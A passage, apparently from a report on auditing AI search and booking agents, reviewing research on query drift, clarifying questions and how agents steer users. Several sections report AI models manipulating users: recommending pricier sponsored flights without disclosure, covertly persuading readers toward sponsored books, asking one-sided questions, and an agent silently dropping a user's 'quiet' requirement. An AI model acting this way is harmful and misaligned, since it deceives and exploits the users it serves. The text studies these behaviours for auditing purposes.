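| Repeating | 32.2% | "Handi-Snacks parent company" becomes "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 78.2% | 20.9% |

Agents narrowed their queries about 2.4 times as often as they broadened them. In the 2005 Dogpile logs, people narrowed theirs about 1.5 times as often as they broadened them, although the two studies defined their categories differently. When agents did broaden a query, they narrowed it again on the next move nearly half the time. An agent that rarely broadens its queries has fewer chances to notice that it has been searching in the wrong place.

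In fact-seeking sessions, repetition rose to 42.68% of moves by the ninth step. The agents may have been stuck or checking an answer, but it is impossible to tell which from the log, because it records neither their reasoning nor whether they succeeded.

The last column of the table shows how many of the agents' new words had already appeared in their search results. If N is the set of words in a query that were not in the previous query, and E is the set of words in all results returned so far, the measure is:

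Context-driven term adoption rate = |N ∩ E| / |N|

The average was 54.35%, or 48.54% when counting only the most recent results. This is consistent with agents picking up ideas from what they read, which is also how a wrong anchor enters a search. But long web pages contain many ordinary words, so some matches are probably coincidences. The measure also can't distinguish useful words from harmful ones. If the hotel agent takes "courtyard" from one listing and "rooftop" from another, both count equally. Even "quiet" would count as new if the agent dropped it and later put it back.

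The study can't show how often agents drift. The log doesn't include the users' original questions, and the labelling model was given only two queries at a time. The definition of exploring includes moving to a related entity, so switching from Einstein to Lenard would probably count as exploration. The software also starts a new session when a query seems to belong to a different task, so the most extreme drift could look like a new search.

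### Finding where the search went wrong

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had more complete records. They ran three models from 2025 in two agent frameworks on 465 research tasks, producing 2,790 records of complete searches. They divided each record into stretches of work, each with a single local aim, such as finding a source or choosing between candidates. Experts, with help from language models, then marked the stretches that contained harmful errors.

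Only 2.9% of the stretches spent retrieving information contained an error, compared with 60.5% of those spent making decisions and 51.8% of those producing the final answer. The retrieval figure is low partly because the experts were told not to count ordinary exploration, failed searches or tentative ideas as errors. Still, the difference suggests that an odd query often does no harm until the agent relies on what it found.

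In one example, the question described a snooker match by the players' scores, the year the loser turned professional and details about the referee. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking these conditions. It then found that Zhao Xintong had turned professional in 2016 and counted this as meeting the condition for the loser, although Zhao had won. The experts judged that the first error occurred when the agent settled on the match. Most of the simpler automated checks flagged only the later confusion between winner and loser.

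The experts found at least one such error in 97.3% of failed searches, but also in 36.9% of those that reached a correct result.

Wang and colleagues also built an auditing system called DRIFT. It lists the claims an agent makes, notes when the agent starts relying on each one, and checks whether the evidence supports it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, from 21.9% to 54.9%. But it correctly identified the first error in only 24.1% of cases, and in 12.0% of the harder ones. An auditor could use such a system to select sessions for review, but shouldn't rely on it to find where the drift began.

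The first query without "quiet" is easier to find, since the user stated that condition explicitly. Dropped conditions may also be common. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested research agents on 100 questions chosen because they tended to cause errors. In the five agents whose plans they could examine, 0.4% to 3.9% of actions departed from the user's intent, and the agents neglected 4% to 28% of the user's restrictions. The first range is a share of actions and the second a share of restrictions, so they don't show that neglect is several times as common.

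The method counts a restriction as addressed if any action in the search dealt with it. The hotel agent could search for "quiet" once, drop the word from every later query and still pass. An auditor needs to check whether the agent kept applying each restriction until the booking.

### Drifting and getting stuck

An agent can also waste searches while staying on the user's request. Soudani and colleagues tested seven research agents and found that most soon stopped making much progress. These agents retrieved fewer and fewer new documents and kept returning to ones they had already seen. In one search, the answer was available after eight steps, but the agent continued for 23.

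*ITER* (2026) found a similar pattern in 26,482 agent searches. It reports that all ten results were new in the first search, but on average only 3.9 were new from the eighth search onward.

Soudani and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for an agent that keeps finding the same documents. An auditor can test for stagnation by measuring the share of results that are new at each step. Drift requires a different test because a drifting agent may find plenty of new documents about the wrong thing. For example, an agent searching for a hotel could find ten different rooftop bars in a row and get a perfect novelty score.

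Drift and getting stuck can overlap, and some researchers use one name for both. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that identifies the actress it needs and then searches for the same film three more times. They call this "goal drift" because a temporary aim has displaced the overall one. In an audit of what the user requested, it is closer to getting stuck, because the agent has not replaced the target or dropped a condition.

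Soudani and colleagues built a controller that monitors an agent's searches for stagnation and can let the agent continue, suggest a new direction or tell it to stop. On BrowseComp-Plus, it reduced one agent's average number of searches from 77.8 to 33.6, while accuracy rose from 37.9% to 47.9%. In one case, however, it stopped an agent that had found the right film but had not yet committed to it, and the final answer was wrong.

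One of its successes shows why an auditor shouldn't penalise a query just because it looks unlike the request. The task was to identify an actress who had been prosecuted, along with her husband, for a play they produced in the early 1970s. Without the controller, the agent made 89 searches and found nothing useful. The controller suggested that the country might have been under a repressive government, first proposing Turkey, which was wrong, and then Greece under the military junta, although the question mentioned neither Greece nor a junta. The second suggestion led to the actress, Tzeni Karezi, and the agent finished in 13 steps.

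Other systems also benefit from changing direction. *Harness-Search* (2026) describes an agent system whose later queries stay unlike its first, which may help it find evidence that the first query missed. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.6 switched to a new angle in 70% of its moves and still answered 69.2% of questions correctly. Soudani and colleagues' controller compares each query with the original question, but treats the result as a warning only when similarity is very low.

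### Telling a subquery from a replaced target

In a stretch of the log with no user turn, a change of target can't be a user revision, which removes much of the uncertainty about who changed the request. The auditor can take the request as it stood after the user's last message and judge the agent's searches against it until the user writes again.

The rule depends on a complete log. If the user can also tick a "breakfast included" box or move a price slider, those actions count as user turns. Search results do not count as user turns, even when they contain important information. If the agent learns that every quiet hotel is full, the user still hasn't withdrawn the request for a quiet one.

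Under the rule, an unfamiliar query isn't always a fault, because agents have to break requests into smaller questions. *PANINI-DR* (2026) gives the example of a research system that has to find out when a president's wife was born. After the system identifies her, "When was [wife] born?" becomes "When was Rosalynn Carter born?" This query answers part of the user's question, even if her name doesn't appear there.

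Lenard's name could enter the Einstein search in the same way, so the auditor has to check what justified the new name. Rosalynn Carter is a legitimate subject because the system has already established that she is the wife in question, whereas Lenard only shares a topic with the target. An agent may still look Lenard up to see whether he fits, but should drop him if he doesn't. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish naming a candidate in a query, which is only exploration, from treating that candidate as settled, which affects the answer.

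A query's wording is therefore often not enough to classify it. In the invented examples below, the same hotel query can be acceptable or faulty, depending on what the agent does next.

| Query | What the agent does next | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "metro stops near the venue" | Looks for quiet hotels near those stops | Legitimate subquery |
| "rooftop bar closing time" for one hotel | Uses the answer to judge the noise at night | Legitimate subquery |
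| "rooftop bar closing time" for one hotel | Recommends the hotel for its bar and never checks the noise | The bar has replaced "quiet" |
| "hotel two beds breakfast" | Checks the reviews of each result for noise | Temporary broadening |
| "hotel two beds breakfast" | Books a room without checking the noise | Dropped condition |

For each unfamiliar query, the auditor can check whether the answer would help resolve part of the current request. If so, the auditor can then check whether the agent used the answer for that purpose and returned to the remaining conditions. If not, the query may still have been a harmless dead end, provided that the agent abandoned it and no part of the final choice depended on it.

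For this test, the log should include the agent's queries, the results it read, and any plan linking its smaller questions to the request. Without the results and plan, an auditor who finds "rooftop bar closing time" can't tell whether the agent was checking for noise or had forgotten that the user wanted quiet. In the hotel session, the later steps show that it had forgotten, because it never put "quiet" back in its queries, and it booked a noisy room.

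## Clarifying questions and what their answers show

When an agent doesn't know enough about what the user wants to choose well, it can ask a clarifying question, such as what the user means by "quiet", instead of guessing in its next query. The reply goes into the log, where an auditor may read it as a plain statement of what the user wanted. Often it is, but some answers depend heavily on how the agent asked.

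Asking for approval differs from asking a clarifying question because the agent has already settled on a request or an action, which the user can only accept or reject. "What kind of noise bothers you?" is a clarifying question, while "Shall I book this room for €175?" asks for approval. A user who says that traffic bothers them has given the agent information but hasn't authorised a booking, and a user who asks for two single beds hasn't agreed to the price of the room that has them.

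### When a question is worth asking

Every question costs the user some time and effort. The value-of-information rule, which comes from decision theory, tells an agent to ask when the expected gain from the answer is greater than that cost:

Gain from asking = E_y[max_a E(U | a, y)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here a is an action the agent could take, y is the user's answer and U is the payoff. The first term is the expected payoff if the agent hears the answer and then picks its best action. The second is the expected payoff if the agent picks its best action without asking.

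Suppose a user who asks for a "quiet" hotel means little traffic with probability 0.6 and no bars nearby with probability 0.4. One hotel is away from traffic and another is away from bars, but none is away from both. The right choice has a payoff of 1 and the wrong one 0.

- Without asking, the agent does best by choosing the hotel away from traffic, for an expected payoff of 0.6.
- With a reliable answer, it chooses correctly either way: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.
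- The gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the agent should ask if the question costs less than 0.4.

The gain is smaller if the user might misunderstand the question. If answers are right 90% of the time, the agent's expected payoff after asking is 0.9 and the gain is 0.3. If they are right 60% of the time, the gain is zero, since the agent would do as well by acting without asking. The gain also shrinks when the wrong choice is nearly as good as the right one. If the wrong hotel had a payoff of 0.9, acting at once would have an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, and even a perfect answer would add only 0.04.

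*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that applies this rule. A language model lists what the user might mean, weights each possibility by how well it fits the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions. REVOIR asks the best question only if doing so is worth more than acting, after accounting for the burden of asking. In a household simulation, REVOIR had to plan cooking tasks around hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, and it satisfied 56% to 59% of them. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR's prompt included example users, and without them it satisfied about 50%.

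The calculation changes if the user can correct the agent after it acts. Suppose each question or correction lowers the value of the result by 0.1, and a wrong suggestion does no other harm. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Suggesting the likelier hotel first is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, because the user has to correct it 40% of the time. In a question-answering test using Llama 3.1 8B, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total once corrections were possible. This reasoning works for a list of suggested hotels but not for a non-refundable booking.

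REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and language models simulated all its users. An auditor usually can't recover probabilities like 0.6 and 0.4 from a log, but may be able to tell from it whether the possible meanings led to different hotels and whether the agent could have undone a mistake. That is often enough to judge whether the agent should have asked.

### From choosing questions to writing them

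In early research on conversational search, systems often chose questions from a list of candidates. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) mentions several resources behind this work, including Qulac, a 2019 dataset for testing questions about different aspects of a search, and MIMICS, which added large-scale data on how users engaged with questions. Rao and Daumé had already ranked questions by their expected value of information in 2018. Language models later made it possible to write a new question for each conversation, so researchers turned to training models to do this well.

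Many of the newer methods measure how much a question reduces uncertainty, which researchers call information gain. Yang and colleagues have five language models answer the same query, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups:

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If three models recommend hotels away from traffic and two recommend hotels away from bars, the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). The threshold for asking is 0.45. A four-to-one split gives 0.50, so one differing answer is enough to exceed it. Another model separately judges whether the query lacks important information, and if the two tests disagree, a further model decides between them. The system then simulates an answer to each of three candidate questions and picks the question that lowers the entropy most.

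This procedure produces training data for a single model, which correctly decided whether to ask in 65% to 87% of cases on three test sets. Choosing questions by information gain raised how often an earlier version of the trained model asked about the right missing information, from 43.1% to 55.2% of cases on one test set. The entropy test can miss an ambiguity if all five models share the same wrong assumption. If they all take "quiet" to refer to traffic, the entropy is zero even though the user may be thinking of bars.

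Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. They reward each question by how much the exchange raises the model's estimated probability of the user's true goal. The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. But missing information was not the agents' main problem. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and only 18.0% when given the full goal at the start.

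Information gain also doesn't measure how much a wrong choice would matter. In the hotel example, a perfect answer provides 0.97 bits of information whether the wrong hotel would ruin the trip or be almost as good. This may be why two methods that measure uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy in one test but used 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

### How often models ask

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VagueBench, which tests whether models ask when a request is incomplete. The researchers took detailed queries that people had sent to a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. An "intent-vague" query hides what the user wants done but keeps the details, while a "fully vague" one also drops many of them. For example, a request for a Japanese restaurant with a private room for a business dinner becomes "Palo Alto Japanese food".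 A simulated user reveals a missing detail only if the model asks about it.

Two human annotators thought that at least 96% of the vague queries warranted a clarifying question. Without special prompting, Qwen3.5-27B asked about only 2% of them, and none of the seven models asked about more than 10.8% of either kind. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the annotators saw the complete query beside the vague one and so knew what was missing. Still, the models nearly always filled in the missing details themselves instead of asking.

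| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks about complete queries | Asks about intent-vague queries | Asks about fully vague queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Trained to ask useful questions | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more often but hardly helped it tell which queries needed clarification. The model asked about complete queries slightly more often than about intent-vague ones. Training worked much better, at least with a cooperative simulated user. An auditor therefore can't assume an agent was careful just because it asked many questions.

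In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine what happens after the first clarifying question. They wrote or collected 1,020 ambiguous queries and extended each into six short conversations, for a total of 6,120. The simulated users are precise, vague, off-topic, self-contradictory, factually wrong or unwilling to clarify. At each turn, a model has to decide whether to ask a clarifying question or answer the query.

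All ten models were less accurate on the third turn than on the first, mostly because they answered before they had the information they needed. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 20.9%. Yet many models kept questioning users who had refused to clarify. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right decision in 14.5% of those conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35.6%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

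A user who declines to answer a clarifying question and says "just pick something" has let the agent choose, but hasn't necessarily agreed with its choice or withdrawn a condition they had already stated.

### Revealing a preference or forming one

Most of these tests assume that the user already has an answer. VagueBench fixes the missing details in advance, and Deng and colleagues score each question against a known goal. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, where they remove answers from a user profile step by step and train a model to ask for them. Questions here can only reveal existing preferences, not create new ones, as with Kim and colleagues' simulated users.

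Like the dress shopper, real users may not have an answer yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use a distinction from economics to describe what people need in order to answer. Sometimes a question or a few examples are enough, but a traveller may need an explanation before they can say how much soundproofing they want.

Researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. This shows that help makes people able to answer, but not that they already had the preference.

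Saracay and colleagues also built a shopping benchmark, CoShop, whose simulated users must learn about features before they can ask for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences, but after five turns of conversation, it and the user together chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. But the simulated user's ideal item never changes, so even this benchmark can't detect when an agent talks users into wanting something else.

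West and colleagues raised this concern in 1999, writing that consumers' choices seemed to depend on the environment as well as on their preferences, and that electronic environments are particularly easy to change. The stage of the conversation probably matters too. *When and How to Ask* (2026) reports that recommenders elicit preferences differently as users move from exploring to refining. An early question is more likely to introduce a feature the user hasn't considered, while a later one may only settle a detail.

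### What an answer is worth to an auditor

A user's answer to a clarifying question may state a condition they already had, state one they formed because of the question, or be a forced choice between options the agent selected. The invented exchanges below show the difference.

| The agent's question | The user's reply | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "What would make a hotel quiet enough?" | "No bars nearby" | The user probably had this condition already, since they had asked for quiet and supplied the detail themselves |
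| "One room faces a courtyard and one has a street balcony. What do you think of them?" | "I hadn't thought of a courtyard, but I'd love one" | The user formed a preference while looking, and it depended on which rooms the agent showed |
| "Would you like the €175 room or the €195 suite?" | "The €175 room" | The user prefers the first option to the second, but hasn't clearly withdrawn the €150 limit |

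Open questions let users answer in their own words, while closed questions limit them to what the agent lists, so the answers are weaker evidence of what users would have volunteered. But closed questions can be easier to answer, and a "no" to "Do you mind traffic noise?" may be sincere. Open questions can also influence users, because asking about breakfast makes them think about it.

The auditor should also look at which attributes the agent offered. If the user picks breakfast when offered breakfast or late checkout, the edit log should include the question and show that the agent suggested breakfast. The auditor can check whether the options omitted something the user had already requested, such as a room under €150, or favoured a hotel that pays the agent a commission.

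An answer is weaker evidence if the user had no way to say "neither". A user who can reply in free text can always object, but may not realise the agent is willing to keep looking. If the agent adds "or shall I look for something cheaper?", the user's choice of the €175 room is much stronger evidence.

An agent may offer a limited choice because the cheaper rooms are all full. The auditor can check by comparing the question with the results the agent had at the time. If those results included a suitable room at €140, the agent narrowed the choice itself.

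### Agreement after a question

Clarifying questions can also affect how carefully people check the recommendations that follow. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half received it straight away. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

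The questions concerned preferences rather than requirements. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. The assistant could then err by recommending a lock that fit the user's answer but would arrive after two weeks.

| Measure | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
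| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were especially likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision they had discussed. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault there, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They also pointed out the fault less often (23% versus 37%).

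The experiment doesn't show that the questions alone raised acceptance. The first group's recommendations followed people's answers, while the second group's were picked at random, so a better fit probably justified some of the extra acceptance. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might check a real booking more carefully. But a better fit doesn't make up for a violated requirement, so the higher acceptance of faulty recommendations is still a reason for caution.

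Suppose the hotel agent asks whether the user and their sister want two single beds or a bed and a sofa bed, then recommends a room that has two single beds but is above a bar. If the user says "great", they may be reacting to the beds, so the auditor shouldn't record that they gave up "quiet". People don't always object even when they notice a problem. In the experiment, participants who later said they had noticed the specific fault had still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time.

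### Asking too much and guessing silently

Asking about every possible ambiguity would waste the user's time and can make the agent perform worse. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra conversation distracted the agent. Tests can encourage excessive questioning if their simulated users never tire and always know the answer. In Saracay and colleagues' experiments with such users, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions.

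An agent that doesn't ask a clarifying question still has to choose a meaning. If it searches for hotels away from traffic without checking what the user means by "quiet", it has made a decision for the user, who may never find out. The usual argument for asking less, that users want results rather than questions, overlooks the harm from wrong guesses. An auditor who counts only the questions will also miss that harm, because the count reflects only the burden of asking.

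The agent can often avoid both problems by stating its assumption, for example "I've taken quiet to mean away from traffic". Luo and colleagues' system does something similar when it answers "If you mean X". The user can then correct the agent without first answering a question. The edit log should record the assumption as the agent's and keep it that way if the user doesn't respond, because they may not have read it or cared enough to reply.

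## How an agent can steer what the user asks for

Before the hotel user agreed to pay €175, the agent had decided which questions to ask, which hotels to show, what order to put them in and how to describe them. Any of these decisions could have led the user to agree, even if the agent said nothing false. Every agent has to make these decisions, but most of the research concerns advertising, because when there is a sponsor, researchers know which option the agent might steer users toward.

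### Which question the agent asks

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions to consumer chatbots. Of the answers that recommended something, 82% from ChatGPT, 94% from Gemini and 97% from the AI Overviews in Google Search also asked the user a question to narrow the choice. Each follow-up question draws the user's attention to some features and away from others.

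Advertisers could pay to influence that choice. Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, work out how an auction for questions might run. In their example, someone searches for "running shoes" and is equally likely to be any of four kinds of runner. A sale is worth $50 to a seller of professional trail shoes and $30 to a seller of road shoes for beginners.

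| Type of runner | Chance of buying the trail shoes | Chance of buying the road shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, trail | 90% | 0 |
| Beginner, trail | 30% | 0 |
| Experienced, road | 0 | 40% |
| Beginner, road | 0 | 80% |

If the platform asks nothing, each seller has a 30% chance of a sale on average, so the advertising slot is worth at most 0.3 × $50 = $15. Asking whether the user runs on trails raises this:

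- Half of users say yes. The trail seller's chance is then 60%, worth $30.
- The other half say no. The road seller's chance is then 60%, worth $18.
- The average is 0.5 × $30 + 0.5 × $18 = $24.

Asking whether the user is an experienced trail runner is worth only 0.25 × $45 + 0.75 × $12 = $20.25, so the platform asks about trails. The runner also benefits by seeing more suitable shoes, but the calculation counts only the value to advertisers. A question about a sore knee would be worth nothing extra to the platform unless the answer changed which advertiser was likely to make a sale.

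Like most tests of clarifying questions, the model treats the user's needs as fixed. Bhawalkar and colleagues urge great care in letting advertisers steer conversations. They make no claim about any company's plans, but they mention that Perplexity, an AI search company, has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions.

### The same transcript for two different users

A biased question can do harm even if everything after it is honest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. Each shopper chose between two products with three features. One product was better on the first feature, the other was better on the second, and they tied on the third. A language model asked the shopper to compare two features, and the shopper answered truthfully. A separate recommender then picked a product without knowing which one was sponsored.

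In one example, headphones A cost 103 and headphones B cost 114. B is far more comfortable, and the batteries are equally good. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, which leaves out the only feature on which A is better (labeled sound quality in the table, as an illustration). A product's value to a user is the sum of its feature scores, each divided by 10 and multiplied by the user's weight for that feature, minus 1/400 per unit of extra cost.

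| | Score of A | Score of B | Weight for user 1 | Weight for user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality | 9 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both users truthfully answer "comfort", since both care about it more than battery life. The recommender picks B for both. For user 1, the values are:

- A: 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760
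- B: 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 11/400 = 0.525

For user 2, A is worth 0.530 and B 0.801, so the recommendation suits user 2 but not user 1, even though both transcripts contain the same question, answer and product. An auditor can't tell from the transcript whether the user lost anything. Li could tell only because the test had assigned the preferences. But with the product data, an auditor can at least see that the question was one-sided.

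Li compared three instructions to the questioning model in 40 test cases. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. A mild commercial instruction, which told the model that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but that the model should stay helpful, changed no recommendations. The model still asked about both distinguishing features in 39 cases.

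The third instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The sponsored share rose by 30 percentage points, to 70%. Compared with neutral questions, these questions left the user worse off in 12 cases and better off in none, and lowered the average value by 0.055. A simple statistical recommender produced almost the same result, so the problem lay in the information the recommender received, not in how a language model reasoned about it.

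A model judge then checked 20 of the targeted transcripts. It found every recommendation consistent with the user's answer, even in the five sessions where the user lost more than 0.05 in value. When it assessed the questions separately, it noted that all 20 left out the relevant trade-off. An audit that only compares answers with recommendations would pass all 20 sessions.

The experiment shows that this kind of steering is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The shoppers and their payoffs were invented, and all the product categories were slight variations on one template, so the 40 cases provide less evidence than they seem to. The harmful questions came from an explicit instruction to be one-sided. The result for the mild incentive is reassuring, but it comes from one questioning model in the same artificial setting.

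### Which options the agent shows

An agent's shortlist may depend on more than the user's request. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues often got different product recommendations when they repeated the same question. Another influence is brand popularity bias, which *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) defines as a systematic preference for big brands over niche ones. The paper acknowledges that this preference may suit the average customer, since established brands often have better quality control. It may suit the hotel user less if the quietest place near the venue is a small guesthouse with few reviews.

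Naming a product seems to lead people to look at it. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's chatbot conversations to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. Their main analysis covered stores that the assistant had brought up and the shopper had not visited in the past week. Shoppers visited the product's page within a day after 2.07% of answers that named a specific product, compared with 0.02% in the same shoppers' earlier weeks. On days when these shoppers opened any product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer. When the researchers substituted a similar answer given to someone else, that share fell to 1.5%.

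Iannelli and Ai call the first of these rates product follow-through. About 98% of answers had no follow-through within a day, and the rate counts visits rather than purchases. The study is observational, so some shoppers may have visited those products anyway, though only 8% of the matched products had come up in the shopper's own messages. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a vendor.

The study also suggests how an auditor could mistake the origin of a revision. After an answer that recommended a product or store, 89% of store visits showed no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed an ordinary web search. Similarly, a traveller might see a hotel in the agent's answer, look it up elsewhere and come back the next day asking for it by name. If the log started with the second conversation, the request would look like the traveller's own idea.

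### Sponsored options

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models handle a conflict between the user's interests and a sponsor's. The models acted as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and their instructions encouraged but did not require them to favour those airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could suggest a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%).

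The second experiment is closer to an agent-proposed change, because the user had already named an unsponsored airline and asked to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 88% of these conversations and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to make the sponsorship clear 65% of the time on average. Bringing up a cheaper flight would have been good service, but the sponsored one had little to offer the user because it was more expensive.

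*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate at which the models recommended the expensive flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models. Showing both prices side by side apparently removes most of a sponsor's influence, at least when price is the main difference. Asking for a table doesn't help with hotels that the agent has left out.

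A model that judges disclosure should see only what the user saw. In the replication's first attempt, the judging model could read the assistant's private reasoning as well as its answer. It counted the word "sponsor" in that reasoning as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship was 3%. In the corrected results, the average for the open models was 72%.

### How the options are ordered

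An agent often receives a list that someone else has ordered before it ranks the options for the user. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a simulated shopping platform places its preferred products first, although agents can re-sort or filter the results. An agent that trusts the default order may pass the platform's preference on to the user as its own advice.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured this influence by randomly rearranging eight products on a mock shopping page and asking models to buy one. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The favored column varied by model, and telling the models to ignore position didn't significantly reduce its effect. The models were less likely to choose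 products with a "Sponsored" tag and more likely to choose those that the platform endorsed.

These are 2025 models, and the problem may have eased. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, report that agents inspect more listings than people do and that rank has less effect on which listings they inspect. Rank influenced the agents' final choices mainly when they used less reasoning effort.

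The hotel session's log should therefore include the order in which the booking site returned the rooms and the order in which the agent presented them. If the €175 room came first on the site, the agent may have kept the site's ranking. If the agent moved it up from ninth place, the auditor needs to find out why.

### What the agent says about the options

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on how order and wording affect people. In total, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers preregistered their predictions and planned analysis for both experiments. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

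The first experiment compared the first three conditions below, and the second added the other two. People in the chat conditions used one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Condition | How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
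| Chat placement | First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | First in the list, and the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | The chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

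Order alone had little effect. The rate for chat placement was slightly above chance but not significantly different from the rate for search placement. When the chatbot also argued for the sponsored books, the rate more than doubled. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

The labels made surprisingly little difference. The 5.7-point reduction was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. People may have noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's enthusiasm. The chatbots also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. An auditor therefore can't assume that the "Sponsored" label on the €175 room made the user discount the agent's praise for it.

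Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but it still influenced many people and fewer of them noticed. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Most people scored zero because they had noticed nothing. Among those in the active persuasion condition who reported bias, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Asking users whether an agent pushed them towards something would therefore miss most cases where it did.

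### How the chatbots persuaded people

In the active persuasion condition, chatbots described sponsored books in 67 more words on average and almost always gave them exaggerated praise, though the praise was rarely demonstrably false. They were also much more likely to link these books to the reader's stated tastes. They often added warnings to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two.

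Belittling the alternatives seemed to matter most. Conversations were more likely to end with a sponsored choice if the chatbot had been especially discouraging about the other books, and the association with personalised praise was weaker. This doesn't prove that the discouragement caused the choices, since the chatbots picked their own tactics and may have responded to signs that a reader was easy to persuade.

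In the hotel session, the agent might have written a warm paragraph about the €175 room and called a €145 room "basic, with mixed comments about the lift". Both descriptions could be accurate. An auditor can compare how much the agent wrote about each room, how many drawbacks it mentioned and whether it left out similar drawbacks of the room it recommended. The chat placement condition suggests that such differences are informative, because chatbots that were not told to persuade described sponsored and other books in nearly the same way.

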